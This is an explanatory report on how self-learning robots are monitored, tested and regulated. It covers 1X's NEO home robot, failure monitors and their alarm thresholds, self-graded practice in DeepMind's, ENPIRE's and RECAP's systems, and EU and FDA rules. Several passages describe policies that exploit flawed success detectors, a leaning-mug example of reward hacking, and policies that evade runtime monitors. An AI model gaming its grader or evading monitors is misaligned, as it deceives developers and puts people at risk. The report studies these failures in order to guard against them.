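The FDA began addressing autonomy more directly in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk partly by how independently a device acts, on a scale from providing information to fully autonomous action. The law firm Katten notes that the other factor is clinical significance, and that the paper also suggests a "competency assessment" before a device goes on sale. Such an assessment could suit a surgical policy better than a comparison with an older machine, but the paper is not official guidance, and it isn't clear that it would cover a system like SRT-H.

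The FDA issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It held a two-day workshop from 2 December on the benefits and risks of medical robots that operate autonomously or remotely. SAGES (2025) argues in a white paper on AI regulation that existing device categories were designed for products whose functions stay fixed. The FDA's predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer agree some updates in advance, partly address this problem.

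Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to clarify what the draft guidance requires for animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The FDA's answer could determine whether approving a surgical policy is practical. Tests on three pigs and three cadavers were enough to add gallbladder removal to the da Vinci SP's label, but demonstrating 99% reliability in live animals alone would take about 300 pigs, with no failures.

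## 1X's home robot and the remote operator in reserve

1X, a Californian company, plans to sell a humanoid called NEO that will do some household chores by itself and others under the control of an employee miles away. A supervising surgeon, by contrast, is in the room and watches one operation at a time. NEO stands 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Because control passes between a policy and a person, 1X needs evidence about both and about the handover.

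### Who does the chores

According to 1X's product page, NEO "works autonomously by default". If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", who guides the robot remotely. The owner can also control it from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), says the robot should be able to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night on its own from the first day. It also mentions folding laundry, but the product page uses laundry as its example of a job for an expert. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't handle any task longer than about 30 seconds alone.

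When the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, the robot did none of the tasks autonomously (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). The operator was in another room of the same building, so the trial revealed little about long-distance control. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that operators would do most of the work at first. He also hoped to ship "a mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026" (quoted in Token Runner, *Who's Holding the Controller?*, 2026).

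1X took 10,000 preorders in five days, each a place on a waiting list with no promised delivery date. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published in April, says that robots coming off the production line were going first to the company's own team for testing in homes, and that some customers would get theirs in 2026 and others later. On 3 November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming", although Børnich had promised to have robots in homes by the end of the year.

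Most of the experience with NEO in homes therefore comes from 1X's staff, who are unusual customers. They know which tasks are hard for the robot, can avoid requesting them, and may be more forgiving when it drops a plate. To predict how NEO would perform in other people's homes, a tester would need to recruit some of those people.

### Data collection and safety limits

1X wants recordings from customers' homes to improve the robot. The Jerusalem Post reported that early buyers would have to agree to let operators see inside their homes. According to the company's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. These may be separate permissions, since an operator has to see laundry to fold it, but 1X could still agree not to train on the video. 1X doesn't sell the data, according to the FAQ. Owners can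 set no-go zones, have people blurred in the operator's view, and refuse to let an operator take control.

Børnich has ruled out having NEO pick up anything too heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. If enforced, that rule would remove the knife handover and the boiling water from the list of hazards. An operator can recognise a hot pan, but when NEO works alone, its software must do so. The rule also seems to have exceptions. A 1X press release carried by AAP, *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, lists ironing a shirt among the tasks NEO has attempted without earlier examples, which would have involved a hot object unless the iron was cold.

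Other protection comes from the body, which has a soft covering, no exposed pinch points and motors that pull on tendons. The product page also gives a figure below 250 for HIC, the head injury criterion used in car-crash tests. HIC is the largest value, over any short interval from t₁ to t₂, of

(t₂ − t₁) · [average head acceleration between t₁ and t₂]²·⁵

with time in seconds and acceleration in multiples of gravity. A steady 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives about 250, and doubling the acceleration multiplies the result by 5.7. The specification doesn't identify the collision. A slow brush with an arm, a hand moving at its listed top speed of 8 m/s and a 30 kg robot falling on someone would give very different values. HIC also covers only blows to the head, so it can't count a scald or a heavy pot dropped on a foot. Nor can buyers rely on the figure as a promise, because 1X's *Pre-Order Terms*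 (2025) state that published specifications are not a warranty.

### What completed chores measure

A hypothetical household asks for 200 chores in a month. NEO starts 120 of them alone and finishes 102 without help. Remote operators complete 15 of the other 18, plus 78 of the 80 chores that the owner scheduled for an expert. The household sees 195 of its 200 chores finished, or 97.5%, and is probably very pleased.

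The policy did 51% of the work. It succeeded at 85% of the chores it tried, but the owner had already sent the difficult ones to an expert, so that rate doesn't apply to the other 80 chores. As in the NIST tests, the overall score measures the robot and the operator together, and here their shares of the work also change from hour to hour. To separate the two, 1X would have to log who was in control at every moment, including whether a "supervising" expert touched the controls.

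Developers often track how often a person has to step in. If the policy gets into trouble in a share p of chores, someone steps in during a share d of those, and someone steps in needlessly during a share f of the rest, then

intervention rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

trouble that nobody stops = p·(1 − d)

A better policy lowers p, which reduces both quantities. But operators may also become more tolerant after watching hundreds of clumsy, harmless grasps. With p = 10%, d = 90% and f = 2%, the intervention rate is 10.8%, and operators fail to stop trouble in 1% of chores. If d then falls to 60% and f to 1%, with the same policy, unstopped trouble rises to 4% of chores. The intervention rate drops to 6.9%, which would look like a better robot on a progress chart.

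The choice of chores also affects the intervention rate. Suppose a fifth of a robot's chores are hard, with interventions in 30% of them, and the rest are easy, with interventions in 5%. The overall rate is 10%. Moving all the hard chores into scheduled expert sessions cuts it to 5%. That may be a sensible way to run the service, but the lower rate isn't evidence that the robot has learned.

The following two imaginary fleets have each done 10,000 chores.

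| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chores in which the policy gets into trouble | 500 | 900 |
| Trouble stopped by a person | 475 | 450 |
| Needless interventions | 25 | 50 |
| All interventions | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Trouble that nobody stops | 25 | 450 |
| Injuries or breakages, if 1 in 25 of those causes one | 1 | 18 |

Both companies could truthfully advertise an intervention rate of 5%. An auditor could tell the fleets apart by watching chores in which nobody intervened. In a random sample of 200 such chores, the auditor would expect to find about nine or ten cases of trouble that nobody stopped in Fleet B, and at most one or two in Fleet A. This check takes little effort, but it requires watching video from inside people's homes, and the sample would exclude owners who opt out. Any blurring of people in the stored video could also hide how close the robot came to them.

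Figure AI, where Kolhar works, uses a stricter rule in its own tests. If a person has to intervene for safety, the attempt ends and counts as a failure, although someone still has to judge when intervention is necessary. Figure also tested one fixed version of the policy for each task across 30 homes the robot had never seen. According to the results, published in September 2026 and quoted by Token Runner, pretraining on video of people raised the success rate from 9% to 56%. A home robot at that level would still often need a remote operator.

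### How a monitor detects a failing policy

1X presents expert help as something the owner schedules, which suits chores that are clearly too hard for NEO. Scheduling doesn't cover a chore that NEO normally manages but gets wrong halfway through. Unless someone is watching, a runtime monitor has to detect the problem and request help.

In their survey, Wan and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person decides when to take over from those in which the robot requests help. ThriftyDAgger, an example of the second kind, requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a set limit on human attention. Sirius-Fleet predicts failures across a group of robots and relaxes its alarm thresholds as their policies improve. That makes sense economically, but relaxing the thresholds can itself lower intervention rates. A company that reports a lower rate should also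 report any change in the threshold.

SAFE, one of the detectors in the survey, uses the policy's internal features, which are the numbers each layer of its network produces as it turns a camera image into a movement. SAFE trains a small second network on these numbers, taken from rollouts that people have labelled as successes or failures. The second network then gives a failure score while the robot works. If the patterns are similar when the robot has trouble with a mug and with a towel, the detector may also work on chores for which it has no recorded failures.

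Sentinel looks for inconsistent actions. Many policies, like Toyota's, predict more movement than the robot carries out before the next prediction, so consecutive predictions overlap. If their gripper positions for the same moment are within 1 cm of each other, the policy is following a steady course, but a 14 cm difference may mean it is switching between different movements. A single difference can be misleading, because there may be two good ways to reach around a jug and the policy may pick one at random each time. Sentinel therefore compares many sampled predictions from each moment.

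A policy can also be consistently wrong. If the policy of Toyota's motionless simulated robot kept predicting no movement, a consistency check would not have flagged it. Sentinel adds a model that interprets images and text to judge from the camera pictures whether the task is progressing. This check is slower, but the delay is usually acceptable when the robot is standing still.

Detectors like these need little extra computation. Wan and colleagues object that they measure something about the model, which is only indirectly related to how the task is going. If the policy's network represents a bottle of bleach in the same way as a bottle of water, its features may look normal while the robot pours the bleach into a glass.

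### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score is useful only with a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Conformal prediction can set that threshold using held-out runs with known outcomes.

To limit false alarms to 10%, a developer could collect 19 successful runs that were not used to train the detector and note the highest failure score in each. If the two largest of these scores are 0.83 and 0.61, the developer sets the threshold at the second largest, 0.61. If the next successful run is like the other 19, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It exceeds 0.61 only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

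In general, with n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A 1% limit needs at least 99 successful runs. The method doesn't require the failure score to be a true probability, or even a good score.

The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With only 19 runs, chance has a large effect on the threshold, and nine times in ten the actual rate will be between about 2% and 23%. More runs narrow that range.

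The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector with random scores would satisfy it and miss about 90% of failures. The number of failures a detector catches depends on how well its scores separate successful runs from failed ones, and developers need failed runs to measure that. The next table assumes a detector that catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful chores.

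| Policy's failure rate | Caught, per 1,000 chores | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 53% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 93% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but with the better policy an operator who answers an alarm nearly always finds nothing wrong. This gives the company a strong reason to raise the alarm threshold. A higher threshold might cut false alarms to 10 per 1,000 chores but catch only half the failures, so five would go undetected instead of two.

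A developer can instead set the threshold from failed runs. If it is just below the lowest peak score among 19 recorded failures, the chance of missing the next similar failure is at most 5%. This is practical for dropped socks, which are easy to collect, but nobody wants to collect 19 burns, and a threshold based on dropped socks carries no guarantee for burns.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

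Both kinds of guarantee require new runs to be statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. Moving a robot from an employee's flat to a customer's house can break that condition. Even if the calibration homes are a fair sample of all homes, the guarantee holds only on average. A good overall figure can hide a few bad places, as with the test sites for Wild Visual Navigation, so some owners could still have a robot that interrupts most of its work.

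Those owners at least know they have a problem, whereas a missed failure is more dangerous because it gives no warning. Misses may also become more common in unfamiliar surroundings. A glass table, a new kind of cooker or a sleeping cat can cause the policy to make a mistake that didn't occur in any calibration run. The alarm matters most in these cases, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. An unfamiliar scene may still produce a high score, which is a good reason to have the monitor, but this has to be tested with scenes chosen to be unfamiliar.

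Software updates also break the condition. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every update. Retraining can change the internal features that a detector like SAFE depends on, so a threshold of 0.61 for the old policy may not suit the new one. The developer would need new calibration runs, and possibly a retrained detector, before each release.

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish formal guarantees from statistical support and from methods that only seem to work. A conformal threshold provides statistical support, but only for runs like those used to set it. They consider interventions triggered by uncertainty still immature. They also warn that an early mistake may do no visible harm until several steps later. A robot tidying up might put a plastic bowl in the oven without hesitating,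 and a monitor that checks for hesitant movement would not flag the mistake.

### From the alarm to a person in control

Once an alarm sounds, the signal has to reach the operations centre and a free operator has to answer it. The operator then has to work out what the robot is holding, what it was trying to do and who is nearby before choosing a command. If these four steps take 1, 10, 8 and 2 seconds, the handover would take 21 seconds. A glass that slips from a worktop 90 cm high hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. At its normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s, NEO could cover 29 m before the operator's first command.

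A monitor's success rate should therefore account for when it raises the alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 failures: 25 more than 21 seconds ahead, 35 between 2 and 21 seconds ahead, and 20 less than 2 seconds ahead. A remote operator could prevent only the first 25. An automatic pause could prevent 60 if the robot can reach a safe position in 2 seconds. The monitor is much more useful if its alarm pauses the robot before calling a person.

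Pausing can cause problems in a home. A two-legged robot has to keep its balance while it waits, and whatever it has started may keep running. If NEO stops while filling a sink that has room for another 7 litres, a tap running at 6 litres a minute will make the sink overflow after 70 seconds. The developer needs to design and test a safe way to interrupt each chore, such as turning off the tap or putting down a plate.

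The wait for an operator depends on how many robots call at once. Suppose 10,000 NEOs each do ten chores a day, and a quarter of those chores fall between six and seven in the evening. If 5% of chores raise an alarm and each call takes three minutes, the calls will keep about 63 operators busy throughout that hour. At the 17% alarm rate implied by the first row of the detector table, they will occupy about 213 operators. A faulty update could make thousands of robots request help within minutes, when the operators' usual experience is least useful.

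1X's privacy controls can add to the delay. The company advertises that owners can leave a list of chores and come back to a cleaner home, but it also lets them require their approval before an operator takes control. An owner at work may take several minutes to answer a message. 1X could ask owners to approve emergency access in advance, perhaps only to make the robot let go, step back or turn something off. Blurring people in the video creates a similar conflict, because an operator who has just joined needs to know whether the person beside the robot is an adult or a child reaching for its hand.

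Testers could measure handovers by triggering alarms at random times during ordinary chores and timing how long the operator takes to give a suitable command. The operators should not know which alarms are tests, and some tests should take place during the evening rush. An average would hide the slow cases. If 95% of handovers take 15 seconds and the rest take four minutes, the average is about 26 seconds. That is fast enough to keep a sink from overflowing, but the operator would still be too late in one case in twenty.

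## Robots that grade their own practice, and the rules on changing an approved machine

Remote operators can finish the chores that NEO gets wrong, but 1X has to pay them, and the policy improves only if someone turns their work into training data. A robot that practised alone and judged its own attempts would need far fewer people. It would also be harder to test, because its grader determines what it learns, and every round of practice produces a new policy that the last test results may not apply to.

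### Learning to count down to success

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. In the main experiments, robot arms followed instructions to push coloured blocks around a table, such as moving the blue moon to the red pentagon.

The robots learned by imitation before they practised. The researchers further trained a general model of images and text on recordings of people doing the task. The model learned to copy the person's actions and to predict how many steps remained until the goal. The recordings supply the labels for both. If a recording reaches the goal at step 60, the correct prediction for the image at step 20 is 40 steps.

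Practice starts with two versions of this model. One is the policy, which keeps learning, and the other is a frozen grader. Let d(o, g) be the number of remaining steps the grader expects when the camera shows image o and the goal is g. The reward for an action that changes the image from o to o′ is

r = d(o, g) − d(o′, g)

If the expected number falls from 40 to 37, the robot earns 3 points. If the block then slips away and the number rises to 45, the robot loses 8 points. When the number drops below a small threshold, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it. After each batch of attempts, training makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it, and the robot then practises with the updated policy.

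Wild Visual Navigation took its labels from the robot's measured speed, but here the label is another network's prediction from a picture. That prediction can be very sensitive. In a simulated task, one arm held a socket while the other inserted a peg. When the socket began to slip, the slip was barely visible in one of the four camera views, but the grading network's predictions immediately widened to include a long recovery.

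In the same task, none of the cameras showed whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a bonus to the reward when the simulator registered success. A real robot would need another sensor to detect when the peg had reached the end.

### Twenty hours of practice

| Task on real robots | Robots | Practice time | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
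| Pushing one block to another | 3 or 4 | About 20 hours | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Pushing a toy banana to a given place | 2 | About 8 hours | 63% | 85% |

The researchers ran the block experiment with 20% of the available demonstrations and again with 80%. Both policies started at about the same success rate, despite the fourfold difference in demonstrations. Practice then raised both rates by about 25 percentage points while adding only about 3% more attempts.

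The banana was a harder test of the grader, because the robot recordings included no bananas. A push in the wrong place makes a banana spin instead of move forward, and the robot learned to push at the middle or the tips. This learning probably depended on the general model's earlier training on images and text. In simulated block-pushing, graders without that training gave erratic results and hardly helped when there were few demonstrations.

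One person watched all the robots during the block experiments, putting back blocks that fell off the table and reshuffling a station if nobody had done so for several minutes. They didn't label any attempts, but the experiments still depended on people doing this kind of work correctly. In a later experiment with many kinds of instructions, the researchers left out the results because some operators had set up the stations incorrectly.

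Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that the robots' success rates can peak and then fall as practice continues, and they call for better rules on when to stop.

### Success tests written by coding agents

In *ENPIRE* (June 2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues automated more of the work by giving each of eight two-armed robot stations its own coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. The agents wrote the success test, the program that resets the scene and much of the training code.

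People provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and specify how accurate and fast the success test must be. To check whether a pin had been inserted into a 4 mm hole, an agent combined the pin's alignment in the camera image, the gripper's height and the measured force. The test for threading a zip tie uses two camera views, because a strap that only passes in front of the opening can look threaded from one side. The agents may study the test's mistakes, but they can't train on the held-out examples or change how the accuracy is calculated.

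The success test is then fixed. While improving the policy, an agent can rewrite the training method, but it can't cheat by rewriting the test. It can still find a policy that exploits a flaw in the test.

Fixed limits also apply to the robot's motion. If an arm leaves its permitted region, the attempt counts as a failure and the scene resets. The gripper has a force limit, so it usually stalls on a badly aligned pin instead of breaking something. Like a factory arm's safety functions, these limits apply whichever version of the policy is running, which makes unattended practice much safer. They protect the equipment at a workstation, but a home would also need protection for people and pets.

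Xiao and colleagues report a success rate of 99% on difficult tasks, including pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. They count a task as successful if the robot completes it within eight retries. Eight independent attempts, each with a 44% chance of success, would also give 99% overall. The real attempts aren't independent, since the robot can respond to what went wrong, and recovery is a useful skill. But the figure is weak evidence of how the robot would perform on tasks where the first mistake causes harm.

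Searching through many policies can also make the chosen one look better than it is. The agents' target for pin insertion was 50 successes in a row. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time has a 7.7% chance of meeting that target in one series of 50 attempts. If the agents tested 30 such policies with one series each, there would be a 91% chance that at least one would pass. The chosen policy therefore needs another test, whose results were not used to choose it.

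### Which labels are human in RECAP

RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, keeps people more closely involved. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.

A network then learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50 steps, so its actions were 20 steps better than predicted. Training marks actions that score above a chosen threshold as "positive" and the rest as "negative". The policy learns from both kinds, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the positive mark.

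The network's step-by-step judgements are therefore automatic, but they come from human verdicts on the robot's own attempts. Training also marks every human correction as positive, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well.

| | Google DeepMind's system | ENPIRE | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people provide for the grader | Recorded demonstrations | A few minutes of labelled successes and failures | A success label for every attempt |
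| What decides success during practice | A frozen network | A fixed program written by coding agents | A person |
| Who resets the scene | One person for several robots | A program written by coding agents | People |
| Corrections during attempts | None | None | On some attempts, by an operator |

In one experiment, a robot often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down, and people labeled those attempts as failures. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time without any corrections or new demonstrations. Practice can remove a specific fault quickly if the labels identify it. If every folded shirt had counted as a success, the same training would not have favored turning the collar up.

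### How a 5% error grows

Suppose a robot practises putting mugs on a shelf and succeeds in 600 of its first 1,000 attempts. Its success detector recognises every real success but also counts 20 of the 400 failures as successes, a false-success rate of 5%. In all 20, the mug leans against its neighbour and will fall when someone moves the neighbour.

Only about 3% of the attempts marked as successes are wrong, but training reinforces this mistake more strongly than correct placement, because leaning a mug takes less care than standing it up and the robot finishes sooner. Suppose each round of practice makes leaning 1.5 times as common, and other failures half as common, relative to correct placement.

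| Rounds of practice | Mug really stands | Mug leans | Success rate according to the detector | Share of failures the detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 62% | 5% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 93% | 59% |
| 5 | 79% | 20% | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | 34% | 66% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The detector is the same in every row. Its 5% error rate applied to the first policy's failures, but practice then removed the failures it caught and made the kind it missed more common. If the detector had instead passed a random 5% of all failures, practice would still have favoured standing the mug up over any particular mistake. A tester therefore needs to know which failures a detector passes as well as how many.

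A developer who also used this detector for evaluation would see steady improvement and might continue to round ten, even though performance actually peaks around round three. The decline after that would look like the one Ghasemipour and colleagues observed, although they haven't established its cause. An independent check would easily reveal the error. A person who watched 60 of the "successful" attempts after round five would expect to see about 12 leaning mugs.

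Ending an attempt as soon as the detector reports success can also hide mistakes. If a mug topples two seconds after the robot lets go, the recording may already have stopped. Testers should let some attempts continue after the detector reports success, and perhaps give the shelf a gentle push.

### Cheap judgements and credible ones

Wan and colleagues find that the judgements easiest to obtain tend to be the hardest to trust. A person can usually see whether a mug is on the shelf properly, but can't watch millions of attempts. A written rule is easy to apply and can be very reliable if a sensor measures the right thing. A trained network can judge many tasks from video, but may fail on unfamiliar ones. Signals from inside the robot's policy, like those SAFE uses, are the easiest to obtain and the least direct.

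How much error is acceptable in a judge's scores depends on how developers use them. Good average accuracy may be enough for ranking finished policies or choosing recordings from an existing collection, because these were not optimised against the judge. Scores used as a reward must meet a higher standard, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well and can turn even a rare scoring mistake into a common one.

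To measure this, Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last policies with both the training detector and a panel of judges that played no part in training. The share of the improvement that carries over is

(gain according to the panel) / (gain according to the training detector)

If a panel judged the mugs correctly, the result would be 24/31 ≈ 0.8 after three rounds and 19/36 ≈ 0.5 after five. After ten rounds it would be −26/38 ≈ −0.7, meaning the robot had got worse while its reward went up. Wan and colleagues note that robotics has no shared benchmark for how easily a policy can exploit a learned judge.

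The panel's mistakes also have to differ from the detector's. In one study in the survey, leading general-purpose models classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as successful, although people could easily tell that it had failed. Several such models might all make the same mistake with a leaning mug, so a small sample of human judgements is a better check than a large panel of similar networks. The sample should cover attempts by the newest policy, because a detector that was accurate on old attempts may not be as accurate on new ones.

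The same problem affects runtime monitors. If developers train a policy to avoid triggering its failure detector, they can't rely on the detector's old false-alarm or detection rates, because the failures that remain are likely to be ones the detector misses.

### What a tester has to approve

If a robot changes every week, the tester has to judge the process that changes it as well as the current policy. That process includes which attempts become training data, what grades them, which parts of the system can change and which tests a new version must pass before people use it. Wild Visual Navigation already called for tests of the learning procedure. With self-graded practice, each version also produces the data for the next, so an error can build up across versions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that an error in one stage of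 a robot system can spread by changing the inputs or decisions that later stages depend on.

The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) identifies two requirements for this kind of improvement: a reliable check on success, and retraining that doesn't destroy the model's general abilities. Developers who look only at average success can miss a failure to meet the second. Suppose a home robot has 20 skills and succeeds at each 80% of the time. If an update raises 19 of them to 88% but cuts the last, turning off the cooker, to 10%, the average still rises to 84.1%.

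A regression test checks that the new version can still do the tasks the old one could. Five attempts at each skill are enough to find a loss this large. A tester who investigates any skill with fewer than two successes will catch the cooker problem 92% of the time, and will investigate an unchanged skill in fewer than 1% of tests. Smaller losses are much harder to detect. By the formula used for the Toyota policies, telling a 99% success rate from a 97% one takes roughly 765 attempts with each version, even though the second version fails three times as often.

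Practising one skill doesn't always damage others. Ghasemipour and colleagues observed that practising one kind of block-pushing also improved the robots' performance on other instructions. But an owner can't assume this will happen, and a regression test covers only the skills someone thought to include.

Amin and colleagues start each training round from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version. They found this useful for avoiding drift, one source of gradual damage. Each new policy still needs regression tests, because it comes from a separate training run and could differ from the last one in unexpected ways.

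A rule that rejects every apparent setback would also be a mistake. When Amin and colleagues trained robots to assemble boxes, the first round raised the success rate but reduced the number of boxes completed per hour. After the second round, the robots completed about twice as many per hour as they had at the start. A company could keep the slower version out of its factories and use its attempts as training data, but it would have to keep the robots that practise clearly separate from those that customers use.

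### Staged release and rollback

Tests before release can't cover every home or factory, so a company can send an update to a few robots first. Suppose it has 10,000 robots that each do ten chores a day, and it updates 1% of them. If the new version breaks something once in 500 chores, those 100 robots will break about six things in three days, compared with about 600 if the company had updated the whole fleet. The smaller release will still almost certainly give the company a case to investigate.

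A staged release is much less likely to catch rare harm. If the new version injures someone once in 10,000 chores, the chance of an injury in the first three days is only 26%. The company also needs some way to notice the problem. If a robot leaves a mug leaning and it falls a week later, the fall may never appear in the company's records, and the robot's own success detector would count the chore as a success.

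If the update is bad, the company can roll back to the previous version. A proper rollback restores everything that belonged to that version, including the alarm thresholds and any success detector used during operation. The company should also remove the bad version's self-graded attempts from the training data, or the robot may learn the same mistake in the next update. Rolling back can't undo an injury, and it may erase useful things the robot had learned about a particular home.

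A robot that changes its parameters after every attempt leaves no time for these checks. Google DeepMind's system and RECAP instead collect a batch of attempts before training. A company could go further by keeping the policy on the robot in use unchanged while a copy practises, then releasing the copy only after it passes the tests.

### Self-evolving safety components in the EU

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its provisions on the independent bodies that assess machinery have applied since January 2024, which gave governments time to appoint them.

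Makers can assess most machinery themselves, but the regulation requires an independent assessment for a safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that performs a safety function. When a system of this kind is built into a machine, an independent body must assess that system but not the rest of the machine.

The deciding factor is therefore whether the learned software performs a safety function. The policy that picks up mugs normally doesn't, even if it is much more complicated than the software that does.

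| Robot | Does its learning require an independent assessment? |
|---|---|
| Fenced arm with a frozen packing policy and a conventional protective stop | No |
| The same arm, with a packing policy that retrains every night | No, but the maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in its behaviour |
| Camera system that stops an arm near people and keeps learning on site | Yes |
| The same camera system, frozen before sale | Depends on whether "self-evolving" includes a network that has finished learning |
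| Humanoid that relies on a balance policy, which is still learning, to crouch safely | Probably, because the policy helps perform a safety function |

The fourth case is uncertain because the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The phrase literally suggests a system that changes in use. But a frozen network can also fail to detect a person for reasons nobody can find by reading its code, which is a practical argument for assessing it independently too.

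A task policy outside the safety function must still meet the regulation's general requirements. The maker's risk assessment must consider hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour changes in intended ways. The control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the robot at any time. Learning must not change safety-function settings in a way that could create a hazard. ENPIRE's fixed limits on motion and force follow the same principle.

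These requirements suit an arm that packs mugs but are harder to apply to a general-purpose robot, whose "defined task" might be to do whatever its owner asks. The maker would be assessing its own policy in the cases where limits on speed and force are least adequate, such as handing over a knife. The regulation also excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's separate rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so the maker of a home humanoid would first have to work out whether this exclusion covers its robot.

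The regulation treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the maker didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Someone who makes such a change takes on the maker's legal duties. Learning that the maker planned would usually fall outside this definition, so the original risk assessment would have to address most of the risks it creates. For a safety component approved through type examination, the maker must tell the independent body about later changes that may affect conformity, and those changes need further approval. That process works for occasional updates but would be difficult for a component that changes every night.

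### Change control plans at the FDA

US law lets medical device manufacturers get some future changes approved in advance. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, allowing the FDA to approve or clear a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the plan.

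The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a maker's plan for changing a device have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change could affect another. If a new version fails its tests, the maker should record the failure and not release that version.

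The guidance covers updates that people install and updates that software makes automatically. In principle, a plan could therefore cover a device that keeps learning, but the maker would have to specify the changes and their tests beforehand. Open-ended practice, in which a robot might pick up any new skill, wouldn't qualify. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

A plan for a surgical robot like SRT-H might allow retraining on more recordings of the same clipping task with the same instruments. It couldn't add appendix removal, which would be a new use. Unlike the EU's rule for self-evolving safety components, the plan could cover the task policy itself, because placing the clips correctly is part of what makes the device safe and effective. But the law covers only medical devices, so makers of warehouse arms or household humanoids can't use such a plan.

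Self-graded practice could supply training data under such a plan, but the robot's own success detector would be a poor release test because the policy trained against it. The maker would need a separate measure of success and a test that was practical to repeat. Software that reads X-rays can be tested overnight on thousands of stored images, but a surgical policy changes what the camera sees next, so stored recordings can't show how an operation would have ended under the new policy. Demonstrating 99% reliability takes roughly 300 live-animal operations, which would add up to nearly 3,600 a year if the maker had to repeat them for monthly updates.
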